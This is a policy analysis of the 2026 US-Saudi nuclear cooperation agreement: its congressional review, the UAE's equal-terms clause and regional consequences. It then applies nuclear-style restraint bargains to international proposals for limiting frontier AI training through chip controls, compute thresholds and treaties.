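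The condition would be hard to meet. The Saudi government says it will recognise Israel only after a Palestinian state is established with East Jerusalem as its capital. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026) summarises a November report by the Congressional Research Service, according to which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's government opposes a Palestinian state and Gadi Eisenkot, a leading opposition figure, has pledged not to allow one. If the President holds to his condition, the agreement could pass its review but remain unused for years.

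### The case for approval and the case against it

Nephew defends the agreement, but he began as a critic. In July, when he had seen only press accounts, he thought Congress should probably seek amendments. After reading the text, he found it "much improved" over those accounts, though he still worries about Saudi cheating and the precedent. Besides the study and the ban on restricted data, he values the role the agreement gives American companies and officials throughout the programme. The United States would take part in the studies and in decisions about where to put nuclear facilities, which he thinks amounts to a veto over Saudi projects.

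The best argument for approval is that the agreement would place Americans in the Saudi nuclear programme, where they would learn who its engineers are, what they buy and what they are trying to do. The Saudi government would also risk losing its supply of American reactors and fuel if it violated the agreement. Without an agreement, the United States would have no such presence, and Saudi Arabia would have no obligations beyond its ordinary IAEA safeguards.

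Secretary of State Marco Rubio made a more commercial version of the argument in July. He said the United States was "not the only show in town" and had to adjust its terms because Saudi Arabia could turn to China or Russia. Senator Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat who leads the opposition in the Senate, replies that both countries support the Additional Protocol, so Saudi Arabia could not easily avoid that demand by going to them. But China and Russia could support the protocol in general without requiring it in a reactor sale. They are more likely to hold back enrichment technology, which neither has supplied to Saudi Arabia.

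Critics think the administration gave away too much. The Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) argues that Washington asked for virtually nothing in return and has tied itself more closely to a reckless partner. It also reports that a US intelligence assessment concluded in September that Saudi Arabia had not ruled out developing nuclear weapons. The State Department's assessment acknowledges the crown prince's "concerning public statements" about matching an Iranian bomb, but points to the kingdom's repeated commitments to the NPT. The Arms Control Association finds this unconvincing because the State Department does not explain why Saudi Arabia refuses an Additional Protocol.

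Some Republicans have similar doubts. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana said it made no sense to fight one Middle Eastern country over a weapon while encouraging another, and called the idea of a purely peaceful Saudi programme "an adorable thought". Senator John Cornyn of Texas answered that comparing the kingdom with Iran was "a false equivalency", since Iran was determined to build a bomb and inspectors would notice if Saudi Arabia tried to build one. Cornyn is right that the two countries' records differ, but his confidence in the inspectors is harder to justify, because the agreement helps them least with secret sites, where a weapons programme would most likely take place.

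The missing protocol is a stronger objection than the path to enrichment. A later administration can still refuse to allow enrichment, or agree only to a small plant under strict conditions. The gap in inspections would exist from the first day, and the United States would have given up its best opportunity to close it. But Washington had asked for the protocol since 2012 without success, and rejecting the agreement would not by itself give inspectors any new access. Congress could improve on both rejection and unconditional approval by approving the agreement but barring any transfer of enrichment technology until Saudi Arabia adopts the protocol.

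### The review in Congress

The President submitted the agreement on 24 August, not 24 July as AGSI states. The letter to the Speaker of the House is dated 24 August, and the Congressional Record noted the arrival of the documents on 27 August, according to the Arms Control Association. The House referred the agreement to its Foreign Affairs Committee the same day.

The 90-day review began only on 14 September, when the Senate returned from its summer recess. It ends on 13 December by the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's count, or on 14 December according to an Associated Press story that WPXI carried. Speaker Mike Johnson sent House members home on 16 September until after the elections on 3 November, so they were away for about half of the review.

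Merkley accuses the administration of choosing a schedule that would prevent Congress from voting. The timing may not have been deliberate, since the dispute over Israel also delayed the submission, but it did help the administration. The new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, meets in early January. If the 90-day count had started after the first days of October, it could not have ended before then and would have begun again under the new majorities.

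Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and three colleagues announced a resolution of disapproval in mid-September. Merkley and Senator Edward Markey introduced theirs on 15 October, according to the Office of Senator Jeff Merkley's *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). The Senate committee then had 45 days to consider it, so Common Dreams, in *Democratic Senators Aim to Block Trump Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia* (2026), expected a vote after 29 November. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reports that the House has no special procedure for bringing such a resolution to a vote quickly, so the timing there depends on the Republican leadership.

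As of 3 December the Senate had not voted. Merkley said a vote could come that day or on 8 December, and aides from both parties expected it to be close. The vote will show how much support the agreement has but cannot block it. Merkley concedes that the House cannot vote before the review ends, and the President could veto the resolution even if both chambers passed it. Congress has never passed a resolution disapproving a civil nuclear cooperation agreement.

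Senator Jim Risch, who said in November 2025 that a Saudi agreement should meet the gold standard, has been telling undecided Republicans that the safeguards are sufficient. The administration has also lobbied Democrats. Wright called senators including Chris Coons of Delaware, who will chair the Foreign Relations Committee in January, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026).

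Members of both parties object to the secrecy of the side letters. On 16 September, 16 Democratic senators and two Republicans, Kennedy and Rand Paul, asked the administration to declassify them. The senators knew of "no precedent" for withholding such documents, according to JNS's *House Dems introduce resolution to disapprove Saudi nuclear deal*. The administration refused. Merkley, who has read the letters, says there is no reason to keep them secret. Senators can see the letters before they vote, but outside experts cannot check whether the ten-year wait exists or how firmly it binds Saudi Arabia.

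The agreement has therefore not entered into force. From mid-December the President can exchange letters with Riyadh, and the new Congress will not be able to reopen the review that has just ended. It could still pass a law making export licences depend on an Additional Protocol, much as Congress attached conditions to the agreement with China in 1985. The President could veto such a law, though that would be harder if Congress attached the conditions to a spending bill he needed. Congress could also restrict export finance again, as it did from 2020 to 2025. Senators could hold up nominations to get information, and committee chairs could call officials to testify about the side letters.

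Merkley and Markey have asked the administration to promise in writing that it will not transfer enrichment technology after the two-year study without a second review and vote in Congress. The administration had not agreed by early December. Even without this promise, an amendment to the agreement would go back to Congress. But the agreement already provides for written consent to enrichment, so a future president might claim that no amendment was necessary.

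## Whether the Emirati pledge survives the Saudi terms

The Saudi agreement does not change Article 7 of the Emirati one, which would still bar the Emirates from enriching uranium at home with both agreements in force. But the Saudi terms may give Abu Dhabi grounds to ask Washington for a change, under a clause at the end of the Emirati agreement's 2009 Agreed Minute.

### What the equal-terms clause obliges Washington to do

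In the text printed by the U.S. House of Representatives, the United States confirms that the Emirates' terms "shall be no less favorable in scope and effect" than those it may give "to any other non-nuclear weapon State in the Middle East" in a nuclear cooperation agreement. If another such state gets better terms, the Emirates can ask Washington to provide "full details of the improved terms" and to consult with them about "the possibility of amending this Agreement" to make the terms equal again.

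The equal-terms clause guarantees the Emirates information and talks, but both governments would have to approve any amendment. The Arms Control Association writes that the Emirates "could renegotiate", which is true only in that they can open talks. If Washington refused to change anything, the Emirates could argue that it had broken its promise of equal terms, but no court could hear the complaint. Article 13 does not list a breach of the equal-terms clause among the violations that allow a party to end cooperation, and the Emirates could not lawfully suspend Article 7 in response.

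The comparison covers only countries in the Middle East, so generous terms for South Korea, Japan or India do not count. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran probably did not count either, because it was not an American agreement to supply nuclear goods. Saudi Arabia clearly belongs to the group, but it is unclear whether Turkey does, because the text does not define the Middle East.

The clause that lets the Emirates ask for equal terms has no deadline. Under Article 17, the Agreed Minute containing it remains in effect for as long as the ban in Article 7 does, even after the agreement ends.

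### The Egyptian precedent

American negotiators took the idea of equal terms from Egypt's 1981 agreement, the U.S. Government's *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States of America*. The first sentence of its equal-terms clause is almost identical to the Emirati one. The United States also promised that Egypt's safeguards would be no more restrictive than those for "any other state in the region", which is wide enough to include Israel. The Egyptian clause did not require Washington to disclose improved terms, but a separate passage required each government to consult the other before doing anything that would affect the basis of cooperation. The Emirates can ask for consultations or a review at any time, but their agreement does not require Washington to consult them before it offers a neighbour better terms.

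Egypt's agreement, still in force in 2009, was less restrictive on enrichment than the Emirati one. It contained only ordinary consent rights and allowed Egypt and the United States to arrange transfers of enrichment technology in an amendment or a separate agreement. Read literally, the clause would have given the Emirates grounds to complain on the day their own agreement took effect.

Perhaps both governments understood the clause to cover only later agreements, which fits its reference to terms accorded "from time to time". Or they may have regarded the ban as the Emirates' own choice rather than a term set by the United States. An American lawyer could now use the second reading against the Emirates, because Article 4 calls the renunciation a "voluntary decision". But that argument is weak. Article 7 makes the ban binding, and the United States may end cooperation if the Emirates violate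 it, so the ban is almost certainly one of the agreement's terms.

### When the Saudi terms trigger the clause

Saudi Arabia may enrich American-supplied uranium only after a joint study and with Washington's written consent. President Trump has also promised, "There will be no enrichment of material!" (Michigan Public, 2026). Washington could therefore tell the Emirates that Saudi Arabia has not yet received permission to enrich.

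That answer would be correct about consent but miss the main difference between the agreements, which is that Saudi Arabia will face no enrichment ban from the moment its agreement takes effect. It could enrich its own uranium in a plant that uses no American technology, subject to any limits in the classified side letters, while the Emirates could not. The Emirates also had to adopt an Additional Protocol, but Saudi Arabia does not have to.

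| Event | What Saudi Arabia gains | Emirati case for consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Signature, July 2026 | Nothing until the agreement takes effect | Weak |
| Entry into force, mid-December 2026 at the earliest | Cooperation without a ban on enrichment or an Additional Protocol | Strong |
| Written consent after the study, late 2028 at the earliest | Permission to enrich American-supplied uranium | Very strong |
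| Transfer of enrichment technology, if authorised | Technology that the Emirati agreement excludes | Very strong |

Washington's best reply would be that the Saudi agreement is not better overall. Saudi Arabia has agreed to use approved suppliers and to accept special inspections at sites where it works with the United States, and it may have promised to wait ten years before enriching without American help. The clause does not specify whether to compare single terms or whole agreements. But comparing whole agreements would make the clause nearly useless, since Washington could always point to some obligation that only the other state had accepted.

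The side letters make the comparison harder. The United States has to give the Emirates details only as far as American law and its agreements with Saudi Arabia allow. If it has promised Saudi Arabia that it will keep the letters secret, it may be able to withhold the terms that matter most.

If President Trump withholds the final diplomatic letter until Saudi Arabia recognises Israel, the Saudi agreement will not take effect and the Emirates will have little to complain about. A Saudi official rejected that condition, telling the journalist Laura Rozen that the agreement "was signed. So nothing to renegotiate", according to FDD (2026), a Washington research institute. American officials could not give Abu Dhabi the same answer about the 2009 agreement, because its equal-terms clause obliges them to discuss renegotiation.

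### What the Emirates would have to change

To get terms like the Saudi ones, the Emirates would need the United States to agree to amend Article 7 and the passage in the Agreed Minute that puts any agreed enrichment outside Emirati territory. If they also wanted an American enrichment plant, they would need changes to Articles 3 and 4, which exclude sensitive technology and facilities. The amendment would go to Congress for the usual review. Because the Emirates already have an Additional Protocol, the President would not have to submit the special report or wait the 90 days that the Saudi agreement required.

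The Emirates would have to amend the ban on enrichment in Article 2 of their 2009 nuclear law, which their President could do by decree with the cabinet's approval. The nuclear regulator would then need rules for licensing enrichment plants. The law probably allows a joint feasibility study, so the Emirates could wait to amend it until the United States had consented to a plant.

### What Abu Dhabi has said

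In July 2026 Kikar HaShabbat (2026), an Israeli news site, reported that the Emirates were demanding to reopen their agreement. It credited the New York Times and the German broadcaster DW but did not quote any Emirati official, and the story ends with the question of whether Abu Dhabi will use its right. No New York Times report of such a demand, or official Emirati statement making one, has been found.

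The DW article contains an expert's description of the clause and no Emirati demand. Nour Eid, an independent researcher in Paris, had told DW earlier in the year that the Emirates "reserve the right to renegotiate their terms" if a neighbour gets a more flexible agreement. The Israeli site seems to have reported this option as something the Emirates were already pursuing. It also claims that the gold standard has slowed the growth of Emirati nuclear power, but Article 7 does not limit the number of reactors.

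The nearest thing to an Emirati response is a column in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. In *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal*, Mills (2026) wrote that Washington had to resolve the conflict between its commercial, geopolitical and nonproliferation goals. This is his opinion, and the government may not share it.

After the 2015 Iran deal, Representative Michael Turner asked Frank Klotz, who ran the National Nuclear Security Administration, whether the Emirates had sought to drop the enrichment ban. Klotz knew of no such request, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. Representative Ed Royce, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that autumn that the Emirati ambassador had told him the Emirates no longer felt bound by the ban. But the two governments did not change Article 7, which contains the ban, and the Emirates did not begin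 to enrich.

Abu Dhabi has reasons to stay quiet again. Enrichment would save it little money, and the pledge is part of how it presents itself abroad. The UAE Embassy's web page *Nuclear Non-Proliferation*, which predates the Saudi signing, uses the phrase "gold standard" and calls the country's programme "a global model of safety and transparency". Eid told DW that the prestige of being the first Arab nation with nuclear power had always mattered more to the Emirates than military ambitions. The Emirates could also use the clause to bargain for something else, such as better fuel guarantees, and may gain more by holding it in reserve than by demanding enrichment and being refused.

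### Why one exception makes other pledges more expensive

A simple model shows why other governments care about the Saudi terms. Suppose a government accepts the pledge if

V ≥ C + nD

V is the value of the access the state receives. C is what the state loses by giving up enrichment when none of its rivals may enrich, n is the number of rivals that may, and D is the additional loss, in security and standing, from each of those rivals.

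Suppose access is worth 10 to each of three states, and D is 3.

| State | Cost if no rival may enrich | One rival | Two rivals | Three rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| C | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 |

All three states accept the pledge if everyone else does. If the supplier then exempts a fourth state, State C's loss from the pledge rises to 12, so it withdraws. State B now has two rivals that may enrich, so it withdraws too. That leaves State A, which had the least reason to enrich, with three rivals that may do so, and it also withdraws. The supplier could have prevented these withdrawals by offering State C something worth 2 at the start, but a state that expects such offers has a reason to exaggerate what it would lose.

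An equal-terms clause makes the first pledge easier to obtain. Suppose State C thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the supplier will later exempt one rival. Its expected cost is then 9 + (0.5 × 3) = 10.5, so it refuses. If a clause gives State C an even chance of getting the same terms after an exemption, the expected extra cost halves from 1.5 to 0.75. The total falls to 9.75, so State C accepts.

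The clause also gives the supplier more to lose by exempting a rival, because the first state may then give up its restraint too. A supplier that cares about this will grant fewer exemptions, which further reassures the first state.

The Emirati clause is a weak deterrent because Washington decides whether to amend the agreement. It also deters only an administration that wants to keep the Emirati pledge, and it did not stop the second Trump administration from making an exception for Saudi Arabia. A clause that automatically released the Emirates from the pledge would have been a stronger deterrent. But if Washington had still made the Saudi exception, the Emirates would have been free to enrich too.

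The model leaves out other motives, such as Taiwan's dependence on one supplier. It also treats every rival's enrichment as a reason to refuse the pledge, whereas the Emirates found the pledge more attractive because it set them apart from Iran. An exception for a friendly neighbour makes the pledge less attractive, because it suggests that a government can have American cooperation and a good reputation without it.

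Matthew Kroenig, a former Pentagon official, writes in the Atlantic Council's *What to know about the new US-Saudi nuclear deal* that Washington had imposed its restrictions on fuel-making technology "on friends and enemies alike", and that exporting enrichment would break with that policy. He wants the joint study to conclude that Saudi Arabia can rely on imported fuel. That would limit the damage, since other governments would see that the Saudi agreement had not led to an enrichment plant, but the Emirates would still be under a ban that does not apply to Saudi Arabia.

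### Iran and the rest of the region

The Arms Control Association reports that President Trump has suggested he wants Iran to suspend enrichment for 15 to 20 years. It expects the Saudi agreement to make a long suspension harder to obtain. If Iran stopped now, it could not resume until at least 2041, while Saudi Arabia could receive American consent in late 2028.

Iranian officials quickly took up the comparison. Ali Zeinivand, a spokesman for the interior ministry, told reporters that "America has a history of discrimination" over who may have a nuclear programme (Salem, Shalev and Gharagozlou, *Saudi-US nuclear deal sparks fear of arms race across the Middle East*). He added that Iran would have more freedom of action than anyone else in a regional arms race. Neither remark addresses how long a suspension would last, and in July Iran and the United States were not negotiating over Iran's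 nuclear programme.

The Saudi agreement probably gives Iran a better argument without changing what it wants. Iran claimed a right to the whole fuel cycle long before July 2026. The reported Saudi plant would also be American-run and closed to Saudi staff. Iran would be very unlikely to accept such an arrangement from the United States, which went to war with it in February 2026.

The missing Additional Protocol may do more harm to the talks. Iran applied a protocol under the 2015 deal but suspended it in 2021. It still has nearly half a ton of highly enriched uranium, according to Salem and colleagues, and inspectors will need wide access to account for it after the American and Israeli strikes. Iran has long objected to stricter rules than those for other states without nuclear weapons. It can now point out that Washington does not require the protocol of Saudi Arabia, although Iran's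 record of undeclared nuclear work is a good reason to treat it differently.

There is little evidence that other governments are demanding the Saudi terms. Kikar HaShabbat claims that Turkey and Egypt are demanding them, but gives no source. Yoel Guzansky, a former official of Israel's National Security Council, told Salem and colleagues only that both countries would be watching closely.

Turkey and Egypt would be asking for different things. Turkey already has an American agreement without a ban, so it would gain mainly from access to enrichment technology. Its foreign minister warned in February 2026 that Turkey might have to join a nuclear arms race if Iran got a bomb, but that warning concerned Iran and came months before the Saudi signing. Egypt is building Russian reactors and no longer has an American agreement, so the promise of equal terms it once had has lapsed. It would have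 to negotiate a new agreement, and could cite Saudi Arabia in refusing the ban.

Jordan may have the most to gain, since it resisted the pledge that Saudi Arabia has now avoided. It has not publicly asked for the same terms, and it has much less to offer Washington. But American negotiators can no longer tell Jordan that every Arab partner has to give up enrichment.

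## Proposals to exchange restraint in AI for access to it

Under a gold standard for AI, a government would give up sovereign frontier AI, the ability to train and run models close to the most capable in the world under its own control. In return, it would get access to another country's models or to the chips that run them. Researchers have proposed several trades of this kind. Most would require less of a government than the Emirates' pledge to forgo enrichment did, and the strictest would bind suppliers as well as their customers.

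Developers train a model by running calculations on specialised chips to adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations (a two followed by 25 zeros), according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

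### Chips in return for regulation

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that borrows from the NPT. Article III of that treaty lets parties export nuclear material and equipment to states without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards. Under the chips agreement, the countries that make advanced AI chips would stop selling them in large quantities to any state that did not regulate frontier AI to an international standard. A new International AI Agency would set the standard and check which states met it.

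An importing state would have to keep track of its chips and regulate its AI developers. Over time, developers might need approval before a very large training run. They would also have to protect their weights from theft, report on their data centres and submit models to safety tests before release. A state that met these conditions could buy large numbers of chips and train its own frontier models. The agreement therefore requires regulation, and resembles IAEA safeguards much more than the Emirati ban on enrichment.

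The exporting countries would enforce the agreement by withholding chips. Belfield thinks this would work because chips go out of date within a few years, so a state could not stockpile enough to stay competitive. Chip supply is also more concentrated than nuclear supply. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Because the availability of other suppliers strongly influenced which governments accepted the nuclear pledge, chip exporters start from a stronger position than Washington did in 2009.

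Belfield also proposes a joint project that comes closer to renunciation. The United States, allied democracies and leading AI companies would build a huge computing cluster, probably on American soil, and train frontier models there. The partners would share the cost, which could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Citizens of the partner countries would use the models remotely, or a licensed company in each country would hold the weights and run them. He compares this arrangement to a central enrichment plant that sends low-enriched uranium to power stations elsewhere.

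Partners would not have to promise not to train their own models, but they could still lose sovereign frontier AI. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the project first, and perhaps eventually only to the project, so a partner's own companies would have to join it or settle for smaller models. The United States would make the main decisions after consulting the other partners, who could leave if they disagreed. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would not be founding partners, because Belfield limits the project to liberal democracies.

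### A halt that would also bind the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) include full renunciation in a draft treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects that AI far more capable than people would cause human extinction if companies built it with anything like current methods.

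No party could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025. Training runs above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Parties would also give up research that makes training more efficient or AI chips more powerful. Within 120 days they would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared, monitored facilities. The H100 is a data-centre chip made by the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

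In return, parties could buy AI chips and keep running existing models. Outsiders normally could not buy chips or the machines that make them, and the coalition could also stop them from renting chips or using models remotely. The United States and China would run the treaty through a council in which each had a veto, and a technical body would manage inspections. They could punish violations with sanctions and, if those failed, take stronger measures to disrupt a dangerous project.

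The suppliers would give up the same activity as everyone else, whereas the United States kept its own right to enrich when the Emirates renounced theirs. In the model used earlier for the nuclear pledge, a government's loss grows with the number of rivals that keep the capability. If every state joined this treaty, no rival would keep it. The treaty would still be unequal, because American and Chinese inspectors could block other countries' training runs. It would also be much harder to obtain than an Emirati-style pledge, since the two leading countries would have to stop. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist yet.

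A paper from their institute, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), proposes that governments build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to halt frontier AI, before they agree to use it. It mentions benefit sharing only as something that might help rivals move toward an agreement, and leaves the terms to future research.

A government considering any of these promises would want to know how it could withdraw. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement with a cap on training like the one in the draft treaty. None of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke reviewed sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. The paper recommends that the agreement last for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume.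 In extraordinary circumstances, a state could withdraw earlier on four months' notice. That is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far, so the parties could respond in time if an outsider began to catch up.

Such an exit would make the promise easier to accept than Article 7, from which the Emirates cannot withdraw unilaterally, but it would also let a customer collect chips for several years and then withdraw. Scher and colleagues worry most about a country that joins, builds a chip industry with foreign equipment and then leaves, so they would require the United States and China to approve every sale of chipmaking machines.

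### What else a supplier could offer

A supplier could offer more than chips in exchange for restraint. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* proposes a coalition, probably led by the United States, whose members would regulate AI safety at home and prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading. They would share the benefits of AI to compensate each other for the burden. The benefits could include money, energy infrastructure, military protection or access to models that companies do not sell to the public. The supplier could limit the risk of sharing a model by offering an older one or one built for a narrow purpose such as medicine, and by monitoring its use.

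These benefits are suitable in exchange for promises about regulation and security. A government that gave up its own frontier programme would have reason to ask for some power as well, such as a vote on how the supplier trains and uses its next model. Otherwise the supplier could become much stronger and stop providing the benefits, and the customer would no longer have a programme to bargain with. The Emirates did not need a say in American enrichment because they could also buy fuel from Europe and Russia.

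Generous payments could also encourage governments to start AI programmes so they could be paid to stop them, just as US requests for the nuclear pledge apparently increased interest in enrichment.

| Proposal | What a state gives up | What it gets | Who enforces it | Type of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Freedom to leave frontier AI unregulated | Large imports of advanced chips | Chip-exporting states | Regulation |
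| Allied project (Belfield) | Money and, in practice, its own supply of the newest chips | Use of jointly trained models | The United States and chipmakers | No formal pledge |
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Large training runs, some research and undeclared clusters | Chips and existing models, under monitoring | The United States and China | Renunciation by everyone |
| Temporary cap (Finke) | Large training runs until the parties relax the cap | The same restraint from other parties | Mainly the parties' concern for their reputations | Renunciation with an exit |
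| Benefit sharing | Usually lax regulation or weak security | Money, models, protection or influence | The supplier, by stopping the benefits | Mostly regulation and security |

None of these proposals exactly follows the Emirati model, in which the customer makes a binding promise to forgo an activity that the supplier continues.

### What a pledge would have to say

Article 7 could be short partly because engineers agree on what an enrichment plant is. An AI pledge would need more detail, including at least these terms:

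1. The state will not train a model above an agreed limit, and will not let any company or person under its jurisdiction do so.
2. The promise covers chips that the state or its companies rent abroad. Article 7 applies only within Emirati territory, but a developer in Abu Dhabi could train a model on chips in another country without leaving the office.
3. All training of a model counts toward the limit, including later rounds and any training that someone else did first. Otherwise a developer could split one large run into several small ones, or start from a foreign model.
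4. The state may run models, adapt them within limits and train specialised systems. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows exceptions of this kind for medical technology and self-driving cars.
5. The state declares its large clusters and admits inspectors.
6. A named body can change the technical limits. In the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could make an urgent change at once, but it would lapse after 30 days unless the American and Chinese governments approved it.
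7. The supplier promises a certain number of chips, or use of its models within a set time after their release at home, and gives notice before any cut-off. A 123 agreement only permits exports, which would be too little for a government whose ministries and hospitals ran on foreign models.
8. The pledge has a fixed term and says what happens at the end. The Emirati ban continues for as long as American-supplied material remains in the country. A similar rule for AI would expire sooner, because chips usually last only a few years.

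The limit in the first term is the hardest part to draft. Negotiators could base it on training, hardware or possession of the finished model.

### Three ways to define what a state gives up

| Forgone activity | What the supplier can check | Easiest way around it | What else the state loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training above a compute threshold | How known clusters use their chips | More efficient methods, or a model that someone else has already trained | Little |
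| Owning clusters above a certain size | Buildings, power supply and chip sales | Renting chips abroad | The ability to run models at scale at home |
| Holding the weights of frontier models | Very little | A secret copy | The ability to run foreign models independently |

A compute threshold, meaning a limit on the number of operations used in training, is the most direct way to define the activity being given up. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities before training it, so operations serve as a measurable substitute. Unlike enrichment, a training run leaves no dedicated plant for inspectors to find. An inspector who arrived a month later would find the same chips doing ordinary work. The supplier would therefore need continuous monitoring, for example by having the owner declare each job and rerunning some of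 them to check the declarations.

By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and many had published the weights. The draft treaty does not try to take these models back, but it limits further training of older models to 10²³ operations.

A limit on clusters is closer to the Emirati promise not to "possess sensitive nuclear facilities". Large clusters are hard to hide because they need conspicuous buildings and a great deal of electricity, and chip sales leave records. But a flat ban would take away the machines a country needs to run models for its own hospitals, banks and government. Scher and colleagues would therefore allow larger clusters if their owners declare them and accept monitoring. Their definition of a cluster includes chips that share a site or a fast connection, so an owner could not avoid the rules by spreading linked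 machines across several buildings.

A ban on holding weights would give the supplier the most control, because the customer could use frontier models only remotely. It would also be nearly impossible to verify, because weights are a computer file and someone could hide a copy on a few disks. A country has to keep buying uranium because its reactors use it up, but it could run the same weights for as long as it had working chips. Once the supplier had handed over the weights, its leverage would come mainly from newer models and replacement chips.

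The most workable pledge would commit the recipient not to train models above a threshold and to declare every large computing cluster, so that inspectors could check compliance with the training limit. The pledge could leave out model weights, since the supplier decides whether to send its own and cannot recall those that others have published.

### Why a fixed threshold would not last

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the number needed has fallen by a factor of three each year on average. If a capability takes C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years it will take C / gᵗ operations.

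Suppose a frontier capability takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations when a state signs the pledge. If the requirement falls threefold each year, the historical rate, it will be about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations after three years. If it falls sixfold each year, it will be about 2.3 × 10²⁴.

| | At signing | Three years later, at 3 times a year | Three years later, at 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
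| H100s needed to finish in 100 days | 58,500 | 2,200 | 270 |
| Cost of those chips at 2025 prices | $1.8 billion | $68 million | $8.5 million |
| Time needed on 16 H100s | 1,000 years | 37 years | Less than 5 years |

The chip figures assume that H100s run at half their maximum speed in a low-precision format, as the draft treaty's calculations do. The number of chips matters because small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think that governments could easily locate a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. In this example, a training run that any intelligence service would notice needs so few chips within three years that the service might miss it.

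The sixfold annual rate is an assumption chosen to show the effect of faster progress, and nobody can confidently predict the future rate. The historical average includes large jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the number of operations needed by a factor of 7.2. Progress could also slow down. If the number of operations needed only halved each year, the same capability would still take about 6 × 10²⁵ operations after three years.

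A pledge with a fixed limit of 10²⁶ operations would forbid this capability at signing, but the state could reach it legally in about 18 months at the historical rate of efficiency improvement, or in 11 at the faster rate. Negotiators could lower the limit by a factor of three every year, but if efficiency were improving sixfold a year, the limit would be eight times too high after three years. A limit that started at 10²⁴ and fell threefold each year would also come to restrict universities and small companies. It would reach 10²² in a little over four years, and 16 H100s can do that much training in a week.

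Scher and colleagues want to restrict research because they fear that otherwise even ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. That solution would not be available in an Emirati-style bargain, because the supplier would continue its own research. As its engineers published papers and changed jobs, the customer would need less and less to break its promise.

Negotiators would also have to decide whether to deny a country a particular capability or to keep it behind the leaders. The threshold in Belfield's regulatory scheme starts at 10²⁶ operations and rises over time, so it covers only the largest new models. A threshold meant to prevent a particular danger would instead have to fall over time. A customer would find a rising limit easier to accept, because it would let the customer build today's frontier models in a few years.

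Enrichment does not have this problem. An operator with plenty of natural uranium can extract less from each tonne and so make enough for one bomb with less than the 5,800 SWU calculated earlier, but the same formula gives a minimum of about 3,650 SWU even with an unlimited supply. Better centrifuges can do the work faster or with less electricity, which makes a secret plant easier to hide, but they cannot reduce the amount of work required. A state limited to 5 percent enrichment will therefore need as much further separative work to make a bomb in 2056 as it does now.

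The Emirati pledge needs no threshold because it bans all enrichment. An AI pledge would need one, because it could not ban the training of small models that companies use for ordinary tasks such as filtering spam.

### Where the comparison with enrichment is weakest

Belfield calls the analogy between AI training and uranium enrichment "highly suggestive", because both depend on an input that is difficult to make and governments could control. But the chips that run a model can also train one, whereas a reactor cannot enrich uranium, so the Emirates could buy four reactors without getting any centrifuges. A country that owned a large cluster and promised only to run models on it would be like a country that had a civilian enrichment plant and promised to stay below 5 percent enrichment. Selling chips in exchange for a pledge would therefore resemble the path open to Saudi Arabia more than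 the Emirati bargain.

The proposers answer that technology can separate the two uses. Training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a model does, at least with the methods of 2025. Belfield suggests building chips that cannot exchange data fast enough to form a large training cluster. Manufacturers could also make chips that slow down or stop unless the supplier regularly renews a digital licence. Scher and colleagues propose connecting chips with slow cables and switching off any chips that inspectors cannot verify.

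These answers are plausible but depend on hardware that is not ready. Scher and colleagues think owners could probably bypass monitoring on current chips, and cite an estimate that well-protected versions would take two to five years to develop. Until then, a supplier would have to keep inspectors permanently on site or offer only remote access. Remote access is the closest equivalent to buying reactor fuel, but the supplier can end it in seconds, while a reactor can usually run for many months on the fuel already inside it.

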